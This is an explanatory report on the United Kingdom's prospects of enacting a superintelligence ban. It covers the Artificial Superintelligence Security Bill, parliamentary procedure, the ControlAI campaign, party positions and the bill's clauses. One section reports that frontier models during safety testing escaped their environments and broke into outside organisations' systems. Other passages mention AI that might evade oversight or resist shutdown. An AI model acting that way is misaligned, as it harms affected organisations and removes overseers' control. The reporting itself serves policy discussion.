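# The United Kingdom's prospects of legislating a superintelligence ban

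## What a superintelligence ban is and how the UK makes law

The United Kingdom has no comprehensive law on artificial intelligence (AI). On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (ASI Security Bill) in the House of Commons. ControlAI, a UK-based campaign group, drafted the bill, which would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability in most domains. The government declined to support it, although Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were still "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

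Parliament has the legal power to ban superintelligence, because it can make or repeal any statute it chooses. Whether it could pass a ban in practice, and do so before any other country, is a political question that depends mainly on who has the votes and who controls the time for debate.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a ban of their own, though *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives it little chance in a Congress with a Republican majority. Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes Sobel's bill as the first in the world to prohibit superintelligence, but Miotti founded ControlAI and has an interest in the claim. Sobel claimed only that it was the first such bill in any G7 parliament, according to a Turkish news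 report, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. Both claims are about introducing a bill, which any MP can do and which is much easier than enacting one.

### The basic terms

People disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can build it. In a written answer for the government, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" but added that the possibility "must be taken seriously". A criminal law needs a firmer definition. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an "ASI system" as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it can overcome the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

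The bill's definition does not cover exactly the same systems as the ordinary one. The bill would not cover a system that outperformed every living mathematician but could not evade the police. It might cover a system that was good at sabotage but worse than people at most things.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 these include models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Because frontier models are already on the market, a law on frontier AI would affect existing businesses as soon as it took effect. A superintelligence ban, at least formally, concerns something these businesses have not yet made.

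Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, in practice large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Legislators are interested in compute because inspectors can count the chips. The ASI Security Bill treats compute as a "precursor", its term for a resource, skill or research objective that brings an ASI system closer.

Another precursor is automated AI research. This is close to what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. ControlAI's draft covers research in which an AI system shapes the aims or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. That would seem to include a laboratory that let a system choose, run and revise experiments by itself, but not an engineer who uses an AI assistant to write code for her own experiment.

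### A ban, a pause, a licence and a kill switch

Public debate often runs these four measures together, although a government could adopt any one of them without the others.

A superintelligence ban forbids one kind of system and sets no end date. Other AI stays legal, as supporters stress. Miotti, for example, calls AI in general vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. A pause, or moratorium, is wider and temporary. It stops a whole class of AI work until some condition is met, and its supporters argue that regulators and safety researchers need the time. The Sanders and Casar proposal contains both, a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on other advanced development until the United States has safety regulations in place. A looser variant is "pacing", the slower rate of development that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for in September 2026. Miotti objects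 that slower development would still lead to superintelligence.

Under a licensing system, a company that meets a regulator's conditions may go ahead, much as a drug company may sell a medicine after approval. Under the ASI Security Bill, nobody could obtain such permission for an ASI system. A developer who set out to build one could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence. The bill also includes some ordinary regulation. It would require AI developers to take precautions that ministers prescribe, and the main suppliers of compute to keep a register of their customers.

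A kill switch is used later than any of these, once a dangerous system is running. In the British debate, the term means a legal power for ministers to order a shutdown. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes it as a last-resort power over data centres during an emergency. In July 2026, American legislators from both parties proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which, Mynet reported, would instead require companies to keep the ability to turn off their own systems. Neither version would make it illegal to build superintelligence.

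### The incidents of summer 2026

Parliamentarians who want binding rules often cite incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an environment built to test their hacking ability and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that some of its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), the cause appears to have been a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner over internet access, not an attempt by the models to get out. Meta has reported a similar incident, according to another Mondaq briefing. Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, called the events "an early warning shot". They are weak evidence that superintelligence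 is near, since nothing in these accounts suggests a system able to overcome a state, but much better evidence that a developer can lose control of a frontier model during its own safety testing.

### Three routes to a ban

A ban could become law through a government bill, a private member's bill or an amendment to a bill already in Parliament. All three routes produce law with the same force, but they differ in who controls the timetable.

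Ministers introduce government bills, which have priority in the Commons. A superintelligence ban can take this route only if ministers want one. If they did, and their own MPs stayed loyal, the bill would very probably become law.

The ASI Security Bill is a private member's bill, which is a bill introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister. Such bills very rarely become law. According to Out-Law, this is because Parliament has little time for them and they usually lack government support. Many MPs know their bills are unlikely to pass and introduce them to draw attention to an issue and put pressure on ministers.

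The last route is to add clauses to a bill already going through Parliament. This solves the problem of time, because ministers want the bill to pass and will make time for it. Sobel and ControlAI took this route when they proposed their kill switch as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and members of the House of Lords have put forward similar powers. But an amendment has to fall within the subject of the bill, so a power over data centres fits more easily into a cyber security bill than a new crime of building superintelligence does. The government can also ask its MPs to vote the amendment down.

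### From first reading to Royal Assent

The Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament* sets out the five steps a public bill goes through in each House. A bill may start in either House. Suppose the government changed its mind and a minister introduced ControlAI's text in the Commons.

First reading is a formality in which a clerk reads out the bill's title, with no debate or vote. The government then publishes the bill with explanatory notes and, usually, an impact assessment, according to Westminster Brief's *How Parliament makes laws*. For a superintelligence ban, that assessment would matter because it would contain an official estimate of the cost to British AI companies.

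At second reading, MPs debate the bill's principle, which here is whether Parliament should ban superintelligence at all. If they vote against it, the bill goes no further. If they approve it and it would require new public spending, the Commons must also pass a money resolution. A bill that set up a system for monitoring compute would almost certainly need one.

At committee stage, MPs examine the bill clause by clause, usually in a small group and occasionally as the whole House. They could ask how a court would establish that a system can "neutralise" the police, or whether the offence might cover ordinary university research. At report stage, the full House considers the amended text and may change it again. Third reading is the last vote in the Commons, and MPs cannot amend the bill then.

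The bill then goes to the Lords for the same series of readings. If peers alter it, the Commons must accept, reject or replace their changes, and the bill can pass between the two Houses several times. Once both Houses agree, the bill receives Royal Assent and becomes law, according to UK Parliament's *Bill stages*. Royal Assent is the King's approval, which is automatic in modern practice.

Royal Assent is the sensible test of whether a country has enacted a ban, but an Act can come into force later. ControlAI's text would also require the Secretary of State to specify the main precursors in regulations after Royal Assent, and a government that disliked the Act could be slow to do so.

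### What the Commons, the Lords and the King's Speech decide

A government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass its own bills and defeat bills it opposes. Labour has held a large majority since 2024, so a ban that ministers opposed would need many Labour MPs to rebel, as well as votes from the other parties.

The Lords can revise and delay a bill. No party has a majority there, and governments lose votes in the Lords far more often than in the Commons. A bill may fall if the two Houses cannot agree, but the Open University's *Third reading* identifies the Parliament Acts as the remedy. If the Commons passes the same bill again in the next session, these Acts allow it to become law without the Lords' consent, provided that at least a year has passed between the bill's Commons second reading in the first session and its final passage there in the second. The Acts help only bills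 that the Commons supports. Peers can add an AI clause to a government bill and make ministers argue against it in public, but they cannot enact it if MPs object.

The King's Speech opens each session of Parliament, a working period of a year or more. The government writes the speech and uses it to announce the legislation it intends to pass. The speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, according to The Week's *What's in the King's Speech?* (2026). Ministers may still introduce a bill that the speech left out, but including one signals that they have set aside time for it. Campaigners for AI legislation therefore watch the speech closely.

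### The political calendar

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024 in a landslide under Keir Starmer, and the new Parliament began on 9 July. Its first session ended on 29 April 2026, according to the Hansard record reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 29th April 2026* (2026), and its second began on 13 May. Starmer announced his resignation in June, and Andy Burnham replaced him as prime minister on 20 July, according to Khaleej Times' *Andy Burnham becomes new UK PM after meeting King Charles* (2026). There was no general election, so Burnham inherited Starmer's majority and legislative programme. The House of Lords Library considers it unclear how much of that programme he will keep.

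A bill that has not passed both Houses by the end of the present session falls and has to start again, unless Parliament makes special arrangements. AJ Bell's *King's speech with UK government's agenda set for May 13* (2026) explained this rule before the previous session closed.

No official source gives an end date for the session. UK Parliament's *2nd session of the 59th Parliament (2026-27)* records only the start. The second Mondaq briefing predicts no new King's Speech before late 2027, because the session began only in May 2026. That seems reasonable, and the session could well run longer. The previous one lasted almost 22 months, and if this one lasts as long, it will end in March 2028.

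The session could also be shorter. In August 2026 Newsquawk's *UK PM Burnham could hold another King's Speech* relayed a newspaper report, based on a single unconfirmed source, that the prime minister might start a new session with his own legislative programme. If he did, the ASI Security Bill would probably be among the bills lost, though a new speech would also give ministers an early chance to announce an AI bill.

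The next general election must take place by 15 August 2029, according to the BBC's *When is the next UK general election?* and the Institute for Government's *Calling a general election*. Parliament dissolves automatically on the fifth anniversary of its first meeting, and the law then allows 25 working days for the campaign. The prime minister can call an election sooner. If Burnham does not, this Parliament has about two years and seven months left from early December 2026, enough for at least one more King's Speech and for a government bill to complete every stage.

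## The cross-party campaign in Parliament

The ASI Security Bill grew out of a recruitment campaign that ControlAI started at the end of 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. By the summer of 2026 more than 125 politicians had signed its statement on AI, which calls for regulation but does not mention a ban. In September 2026 a smaller group of MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a ban.

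### How ControlAI recruits

ControlAI's staff write to politicians they have never met to ask for a meeting, where they explain why they think superintelligence could lead to human extinction and ask the politician to sign. Afterwards they encourage supportive politicians to do more, such as speaking in a debate or sponsoring an amendment. The most detailed account of this work is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-writer. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they took many of their figures from ControlAI. They disclose the conflict of interest.

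By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza, about three UK advisers had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. Just under half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. That would explain roughly 80 of the campaign's 125 signatures by then, so the other signatories probably signed by email or before a meeting began. Pressure from voters seems to have mattered less. ControlAI gives the public a tool for writing to MPs. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to them.

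The campaign also has wealthy supporters. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among ControlAI's backers.

### What the signatories have agreed to

A politician can accept that AI might cause human extinction without wanting a law about it. Another might want binding regulation because of chatbots or fraud and give little thought to extinction. Many people who accept the extinction risk, want binding regulation, or both have not gone as far as supporting a superintelligence ban.

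ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which parliamentarians sign, is three short paragraphs long. The first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction a priority. The second praises specialised AI for its benefits to science, growth and public services, then adds that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." In the third, signatories ask the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation" for the most powerful systems, so that it can have the benefits of AI with less of the risk. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto.

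Signatories therefore commit themselves firmly on regulation and the threat to security, but less so on extinction, because the text only reports what other people have said about it. An MP who signed could later consistently vote for a licensing system and against a ban.

ControlAI has a different text for the public. *Sign our open statement* calls on governments for "binding rules to prevent the development of dangerous AI models", and ControlAI says more than 200,000 people have signed it so far. This wording is closer to a ban, although it doesn't specify which models are "dangerous". The same page advertises that more than 100 UK lawmakers support ControlAI's "statement about AI Risk", so a reader could easily conclude that the lawmakers had signed the stronger wording.

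The September letter does commit its signatories to a ban. Stan (2026) reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that the letter asks the prime minister to support Sobel's bill and to use the UK's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They want a "coalition of the willing" against what they call a national and international security threat. The letter's signatories only partly overlap with the statement's. For example, Floella Benjamin, the broadcaster and peer, signed the letter but was not on ControlAI's list of supporters in May.

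| Text | Extinction risk | Binding regulation | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement for parliamentarians | Reports the warnings of others | Yes | No |
| Open statement for the public | Reports the warnings of others and demands action | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Letter to Burnham, 11 September 2026 | Calls superintelligence a security threat | Yes, through Sobel's bill | Yes |

Individual supporters differ as well. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a Labour supporter of the campaign argued for an AI bill "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal". The article cited more than 100 parliamentarians as allies, but it also accurately quoted the statement, which showed that they had agreed only to regulation. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally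 recognized as a national and global security threat*, that she wanted investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails", but she did not list a ban among her aims.

Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, shares the alarm but wants a different remedy. In September 2026, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, he proposed a treaty for the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". Such a treaty could still allow someone to build superintelligence eventually.

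### The numbers

ControlAI announced in December 2025 that it had more than 100 supporters. CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025) described them as members of both Houses at Westminster and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The total was 125 on 5 May 2026. Ahmed put it at "more than 125" at the end of July, and Sobel gave a similar figure later that summer in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. Recruitment to the statement may have slowed after May, or the campaign may have kept using a round number.

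Of the 125, lgonza counted 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's public list in May had 120 names: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 devolved members (16 in Scotland, nine in Wales and seven in Northern Ireland). The devolved members cannot vote on a bill at Westminster. Scotland and Wales held elections that month, so some of these members may have lost their seats.

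The 44 MPs are just under 7% of the 650 in the Commons. The table compares the number from each party with the seats that party won at the 2024 election.

| Party | MPs on ControlAI's list, May 2026 | Seats won in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 5 | 9 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 |
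| Social Democratic and Labour Party | 1 | 2 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 |

The campaign is cross-party, but its support is uneven. In the Commons, it has the support of every Plaid Cymru MP, all four Greens elected in 2024 and about one in 16 Labour MPs, but hardly any Conservatives or Liberal Democrats. Conservatives are much more prominent in the Lords, where they make up at least a dozen of the campaign's 44 supporters. They include Viscount Camrose, who was AI minister in the last government. Lord Clement-Jones is among the Liberal Democrat peers who support it.

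### The debates

On 10 December 2025 MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the subject. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate with help from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. According to the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament (2025), Mohamed described superintelligence as a possible cause of human extinction and asked for an AI bill and perhaps a new select committee. Other speakers, most of whom had three minutes, talked about deepfakes, mental health chatbots, scams, copyright and the school curriculum.

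Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru was the only speaker to call for a prohibition. Citing the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, he proposed that it last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and under democratic control. He said the ban would have to be global to work and include the United States and China. He therefore asked ministers to bring those governments together, as the UK had done at its 2023 AI safety summit, and did not ask Parliament to legislate first. His argument supports British leadership more than it supports a ban that applied only in Britain.

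Some MPs questioned whether Parliament should regulate the technology at all. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, compared it to regulating the wheel instead of the car, and wanted rules about how people use AI. He distinguished current systems from a future general AI, which he called "a whole new question". The Labour MP Mark Sewards, who had tested an AI version of himself on his constituents, said that businesses needed room to experiment, but also favoured proportionate regulation. Both men were wary of broad rules, but neither argument is a direct objection to a ban on superintelligence alone.

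Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied for the government. He argued that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, where the risks arise, and he pointed to existing law on data protection, equality, competition and online safety. His only comment on new AI legislation was that the government did not speculate about future sessions. He answered Lake by listing the UK's work with allies and at the G7, the OECD and the UN. He did not address the proposed prohibition or mention superintelligence.

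Peers have discussed superintelligence more directly. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative and a ControlAI supporter, called its arrival "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In his question to ministers, he quoted a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". In the extracts in Westminster Brief's *AI systems risks*, another speaker praised the Conservatives' record and wanted a stronger AI Safety Institute that would not impede growth. A third blamed development without accountability for making advanced AI unsafe "by design".

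Lord Leong, answering for the government, accepted that the MI5 warning showed AI to be "more than just a technical matter". He told peers that it now affected national security, the economy and public safety, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). The government's answer was more cautious when the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath raised superintelligence again on 26 January. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that ministers again called it a matter of debate and pointed to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, as their means of spotting new risks.

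Ministers gave similar answers on regulation for the next few months. On 20 May an MP asked in the Commons whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough, given warnings of risks comparable to nuclear weapons. The minister cited existing rules at the point of use and new powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief). In a Lords debate on 4 June, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, pressed for a bill covering AI in every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such a law would be much broader than a superintelligence ban, and someone could easily support either without the other.

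Lake led a backbench debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber on 19 November 2026. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the chamber's first on the subject. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had expected Lake to make his case there on 26 October. In a preview of the November debate, Lake pointed to AI agents that had hacked companies and breached government systems. He planned to ask ministers to restrict the development of "runaway machine intelligence", introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems, and use the G20 presidency to lead international cooperation.

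Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that Lake argued in the debate that regulation had fallen behind more powerful systems, even as AI brought economic and scientific benefits. On 30 November, Burnham spoke about AI to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Lake welcomed Burnham's promise to seek an international agreement and called for "common standards and safeguards". This is milder than the global prohibition Lake had proposed a year earlier, but he was responding to the prime minister's announcement and may not have changed his mind.

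### Where the parties stand

Labour's view of the danger has changed much more than its view of the remedy. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham warned that AI systems were close to being able to build themselves without human control. He wants other countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. But his government has not adopted a superintelligence ban as the way to ensure this, and it does not support Sobel's bill.

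Narayan, whom Burnham has since promoted to attend Cabinet, took catastrophic risk seriously before he held office. Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* quoted him telling an earlier conference that people should discuss it alongside more immediate harms, in a "yes, and" way. In October 2026 he said the world was entering "the age of superintelligence" and called for machines "that leave us human beings in charge", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

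On 1 December 2026 Times Radio asked the AI minister about an AI expert who said the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. This was an unusual thing for a serving minister to say, but he went straight on to a different worry, that Britain would depend on foreign companies as it had with earlier technology. His long-term answer was to build AI in Britain, "shaped by our values". ControlAI's supporters can fairly quote him on the size of the risk, but he did not argue for prohibiting any AI.

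The Conservative front bench has criticised Labour for delay without calling for a ban. In the Westminster Hall debate, Ben Spencer said the government's inconsistency over its promised AI law was hurting public and business confidence. He also warned against copying the European Union's approach. On existential risk, he argued that expecting hostile states to observe international agreements was "naive at best and dangerous at worst", and that the UK had to develop its own capabilities at speed. He was making the main security argument against a ban, that a country that stopped first might leave itself exposed to one that carried on. Sobel answers that superintelligence would be "a danger to the country that built it", because nobody could control it, and so would be useless as a weapon. If Sobel is right, a country would lose no security by falling behind in this one area. Spencer's argument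 holds only if at least some of the systems a ban would cover are controllable and useful for defence.

The Liberal Democrats want more regulation than either. In the same debate, their technology spokesperson, Victoria Collins, asked for an AI bill, a digital bill of rights and an international AI safety agency, which she thought could be based in the UK. In September their leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham at Prime Minister's Questions about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safer. On those occasions, neither Collins nor Davey proposed a ban.

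Plaid Cymru comes closest to having a party position in favour of restricting superintelligence. Lake has presented the cause as his party's as well as his own, and all its MPs have signed ControlAI's statement. By May, every Green MP had signed except Hannah Spencer, who had won a by-election in February. More than half of the SNP's MPs had also signed, and SNP politicians were among those who wrote to Burnham in September. These politicians signed as individuals, which does not commit their parties to voting for the bill. Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party said in the Westminster Hall debate that he knew very little about the technology and wanted a balance between its benefits and dangers. No Reform UK MP was on ControlAI's list.

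### What the public wants

Politicians on several sides claim public support for stricter AI rules, but the figures they have quoted in Parliament are about regulation in general. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 72% of people said that proper regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Few people would object to proper regulation of anything, and those who agreed may have been thinking of facial recognition or medical advice. The result also measures comfort with AI rather than support for a ban.

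According to Westminster Brief, a peer claimed in the Lords on 16 July 2026 that nine in ten of the British public "clearly want" mandatory standards for AI, but he did not name a poll in his question. The minister replied by describing the government's investment in infrastructure and British AI capabilities. Ahmed also described public support for ControlAI's cause as high, without giving a figure.

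Support for a ban would depend on how a poll worded the question, so it can't be inferred from high support for regulation. People might answer differently about AI "smarter than humans" than about AI able to overcome the armed forces, which is closer to the bill's definition. Mentioning extinction first would probably raise support, while mentioning new medicines or Chinese competition would probably lower it. The result would also depend on whether the question described a ban in Britain alone or one that other countries had agreed to join.

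### From signatures to votes

Sceptics have a strong case that the campaign lacks the votes. Even if every opposition MP who takes part in votes supported a ban, which Spencer's speech makes very unlikely, around 90 Labour MPs would have to join them to defeat the government in a full vote, based on the 2024 election results. Only 25 Labour MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May, and it does not commit them to a ban. Some of the 25, such as John McDonnell and Rachael Maskell, have a long record of defying their leaders. Others may have signed because it did not require defiance, since a Labour MP takes very little risk in asking the government to keep its own manifesto promise. lgonza's rating of the statement as a "high" commitment therefore seems too generous, at least for Labour members. The September letter is better evidence of commitment, since its signatories asked for a bill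 that ministers had already declined to support. But many of them were peers, and even if all had been MPs, they would have made up little more than a tenth of the Commons.

Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicts that the bill will make little further progress without government backing. ControlAI's supporters reply that the coalition's size matters less than how quickly it formed. lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and found it among the fastest, given its small staff and an issue that few politicians had considered before. Zero Hour, a climate group with a similar approach, took about five and a half years to win the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers for its Climate and Nature Bill. That comparison is less encouraging than lgonza suggests, because Zero Hour's bill has not become law even though the group gained more than four times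 as many MPs as ControlAI had in May.

ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, has another explanation for the government's inaction. CARE quoted him as saying that AI companies were lobbying the British and American governments to stall regulation. Official records give this some support. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The two figures are not directly comparable because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, and lgonza accepts that meetings alone do not prove undue influence. Still, the figures point to a weakness in the campaign, since most of its supporters are backbenchers and peers, while ministers decide which bills get government time.

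Two of lgonza's other examples show how backbench support can eventually lead to legislation. In 2011 the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs. That October 81 Conservatives defied their leaders to vote for a referendum, but lost heavily. The referendum came in 2016, after David Cameron adopted the policy and his government legislated for it. Friends of the Earth succeeded more quickly with its Big Ask campaign for a climate change law, which began in 2005. It persuaded 412 MPs, nearly two thirds of the Commons, to sign a parliamentary motion, though lgonza notes that signing one is a small commitment for an MP. Ministers announced a government bill within 18 months, and it became law as the Climate Change Act in 2008.

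## What the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would prohibit

The fullest public text of the ASI Security Bill is a 42-clause draft that ControlAI produced in May 2026. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The clause numbers here come from that draft because Parliament does not appear to have published its own version. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists only a ten-minute-rule motion called "Artificial superintelligence" for 8 September. Under that procedure, an MP makes a short speech asking for permission to introduce a bill and does not need a finished text on the day.

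A version slightly different from the May draft may exist. ControlAI released a draft on 7 September, the day before Sobel's speech, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Out-Law and Mondaq later quoted a definition of superintelligence that uses "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities". The difference is immaterial, but if ControlAI revised that clause, it may have revised others.

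### The definition of an ASI system

Clause 2 defines an AI system as anything that can adapt its behaviour to its inputs or surroundings in ways its developers did not fully specify. This includes chatbots and many spam filters.

Clause 3 defines an ASI system more narrowly, as one able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police and so cause serious damage to UK security. The test concerns what a system can do, so a prosecutor would not have to show that it had harmed anyone or had goals of its own.

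The draft's five verbs set very different standards. Hardly anything could neutralise the armed forces, but ordinary criminals circumvent the police every day with encrypted phones. The words "serious damage" therefore do the most to narrow the ban, but the draft does not define them. A hacking system that could black out a region and hide its tracks might already be covered.

Clause 3 also does not require the system to act by itself. Sobel's earlier kill switch amendment did. According to ControlAI, it defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Under clause 3, a tool that hostile spies fully controlled could be an ASI system. When Sobel introduced the bill, he told MPs that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right", able to improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts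 to shut it down, Out-Law reported. Clause 3's definition includes none of these abilities.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the American proposal from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would cover a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test is broader than ControlAI's because a harmless system could meet it. The second is much narrower because it would exclude a system that could do grave damage to one country without threatening humanity as a whole.

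### Resources, skills and automated research

A ban on finished ASI systems alone might come too late to prevent one, so the draft also covers their precursors. Clauses 4 to 6 sort these into resources, skills and "accelerants", meaning research goals that would make an ASI system much more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary would name the precursors in regulations and would have to include the main ones.

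Compute is the only resource on the compulsory list. Clause 4 defines it as equipment built or set up mainly to speed up AI work, but sets no minimum, so the definition would cover a small university cluster as well as the largest data centre unless the regulations set one.

The compulsory skills are the four in the table.

| Precursor skill | What the AI system can do independently |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity attack | Gain unauthorised access to information systems, networks or digital infrastructure |
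| Human manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into actions that foreseeably cause serious harm, or that are materially contrary to public safety, public health or national security |
| Financial resource acquisition | Obtain or control enough money, credit or revenue to acquire infrastructure, staff or other resources |
| High-risk technology development | Design, produce, modify or procure technology that poses a substantial risk to public safety or national security, such as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons |

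A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", meaning that people play a nominal part, merely supply access or carry out its instructions, or otherwise lack meaningful control over the important steps. An agent that finds a security weakness and breaks in after a one-line instruction would probably count, but a program that suggests possible weaknesses to a security engineer, who then decides what to try, would not. The manipulation skill also has an exception for opinions and conduct that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects, which seems intended to keep political persuasion out of the bill.

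The only compulsory accelerant is automated AI research, which an AI system shapes without a person approving each important stage beforehand. Clause 6 lists many tasks, including choosing hypotheses, designing experiments, generating training data, adjusting reward mechanisms and designing AI chips. A system that redesigned an AI chip without such approval could fall under the clause even if it did no work on an AI model.

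### Intentional and reckless development

Clause 7 creates two offences. The first is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop an ASI system or to "facilitate" its development. Facilitation includes any automated AI research and any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. A defendant cannot rely on good intentions, voluntary safety codes, or the argument that the work was a by-product of research for another purpose.

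Alternatively, the prosecution can prove recklessness. It must show a substantial risk that the defendant's activities could develop an ASI system or facilitate its development. It must also show that the defendant either failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped.

Clause 8 makes both parts easier to prove. If the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes that the risk was substantial. If the developer also broke the official safety rules in a way connected with the risk, that is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. The court must then weigh any other precautions, how foreseeable the risk was, and whether the developer ignored warnings or test results.

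Under clause 8, extra precautions count in the developer's favour only if they were meant to prevent an ASI system from coming into existence, not to manage one once it exists. A company could therefore rely on having removed hacking material from a model's training data, but not on having built a dangerous model inside an isolated network.

Two other offences do not depend on a presumption. Clause 9 forbids intentionally deploying or operating an ASI system, and clause 14 forbids automated AI research without requiring the prosecution to show any risk, recklessness or improvement in a dangerous skill. These prohibitions bind the Crown, so they would also apply to government laboratories and the intelligence services.

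### Duties on compute suppliers and developers

Clause 12 would let the Home Secretary designate compute suppliers, starting with those that provide a large share of the national total. Each designated supplier would have to record its customers, how much compute they received and, as far as it knew, what they wanted it for. It would also have to send the Home Secretary regular returns on its total capacity and largest customers. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of using compute for an offence. Banks already have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering.

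Clause 13 places more demanding duties on developers. The Home Secretary must prescribe precautions against material improvements in the four skills. The rules must require developers to filter their training data and make sure training does not reward dangerous behaviour. The rules must also cover abilities that are not precursor skills but are likely to improve one. General programming ability is an obvious candidate, because understanding how software works makes it easier to find ways to break it.

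Before making these rules, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment". This must explain which dangers the rules address, how each precaution is supposed to help, and why the precautions are together adequate and go no further than necessary. Ministers must review the assessment at least every six months. The burden on each developer must also be proportionate to the risk its work poses, so a company making a medical scheduling tool should have little to do to comply.

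### Penalties

An individual who commits an offence under clause 7 or 9 faces up to life imprisonment. The Los Angeles Times reports a maximum of 20 years in the American bill. Breaking the ban on automated AI research carries the same penalties as building an ASI system.

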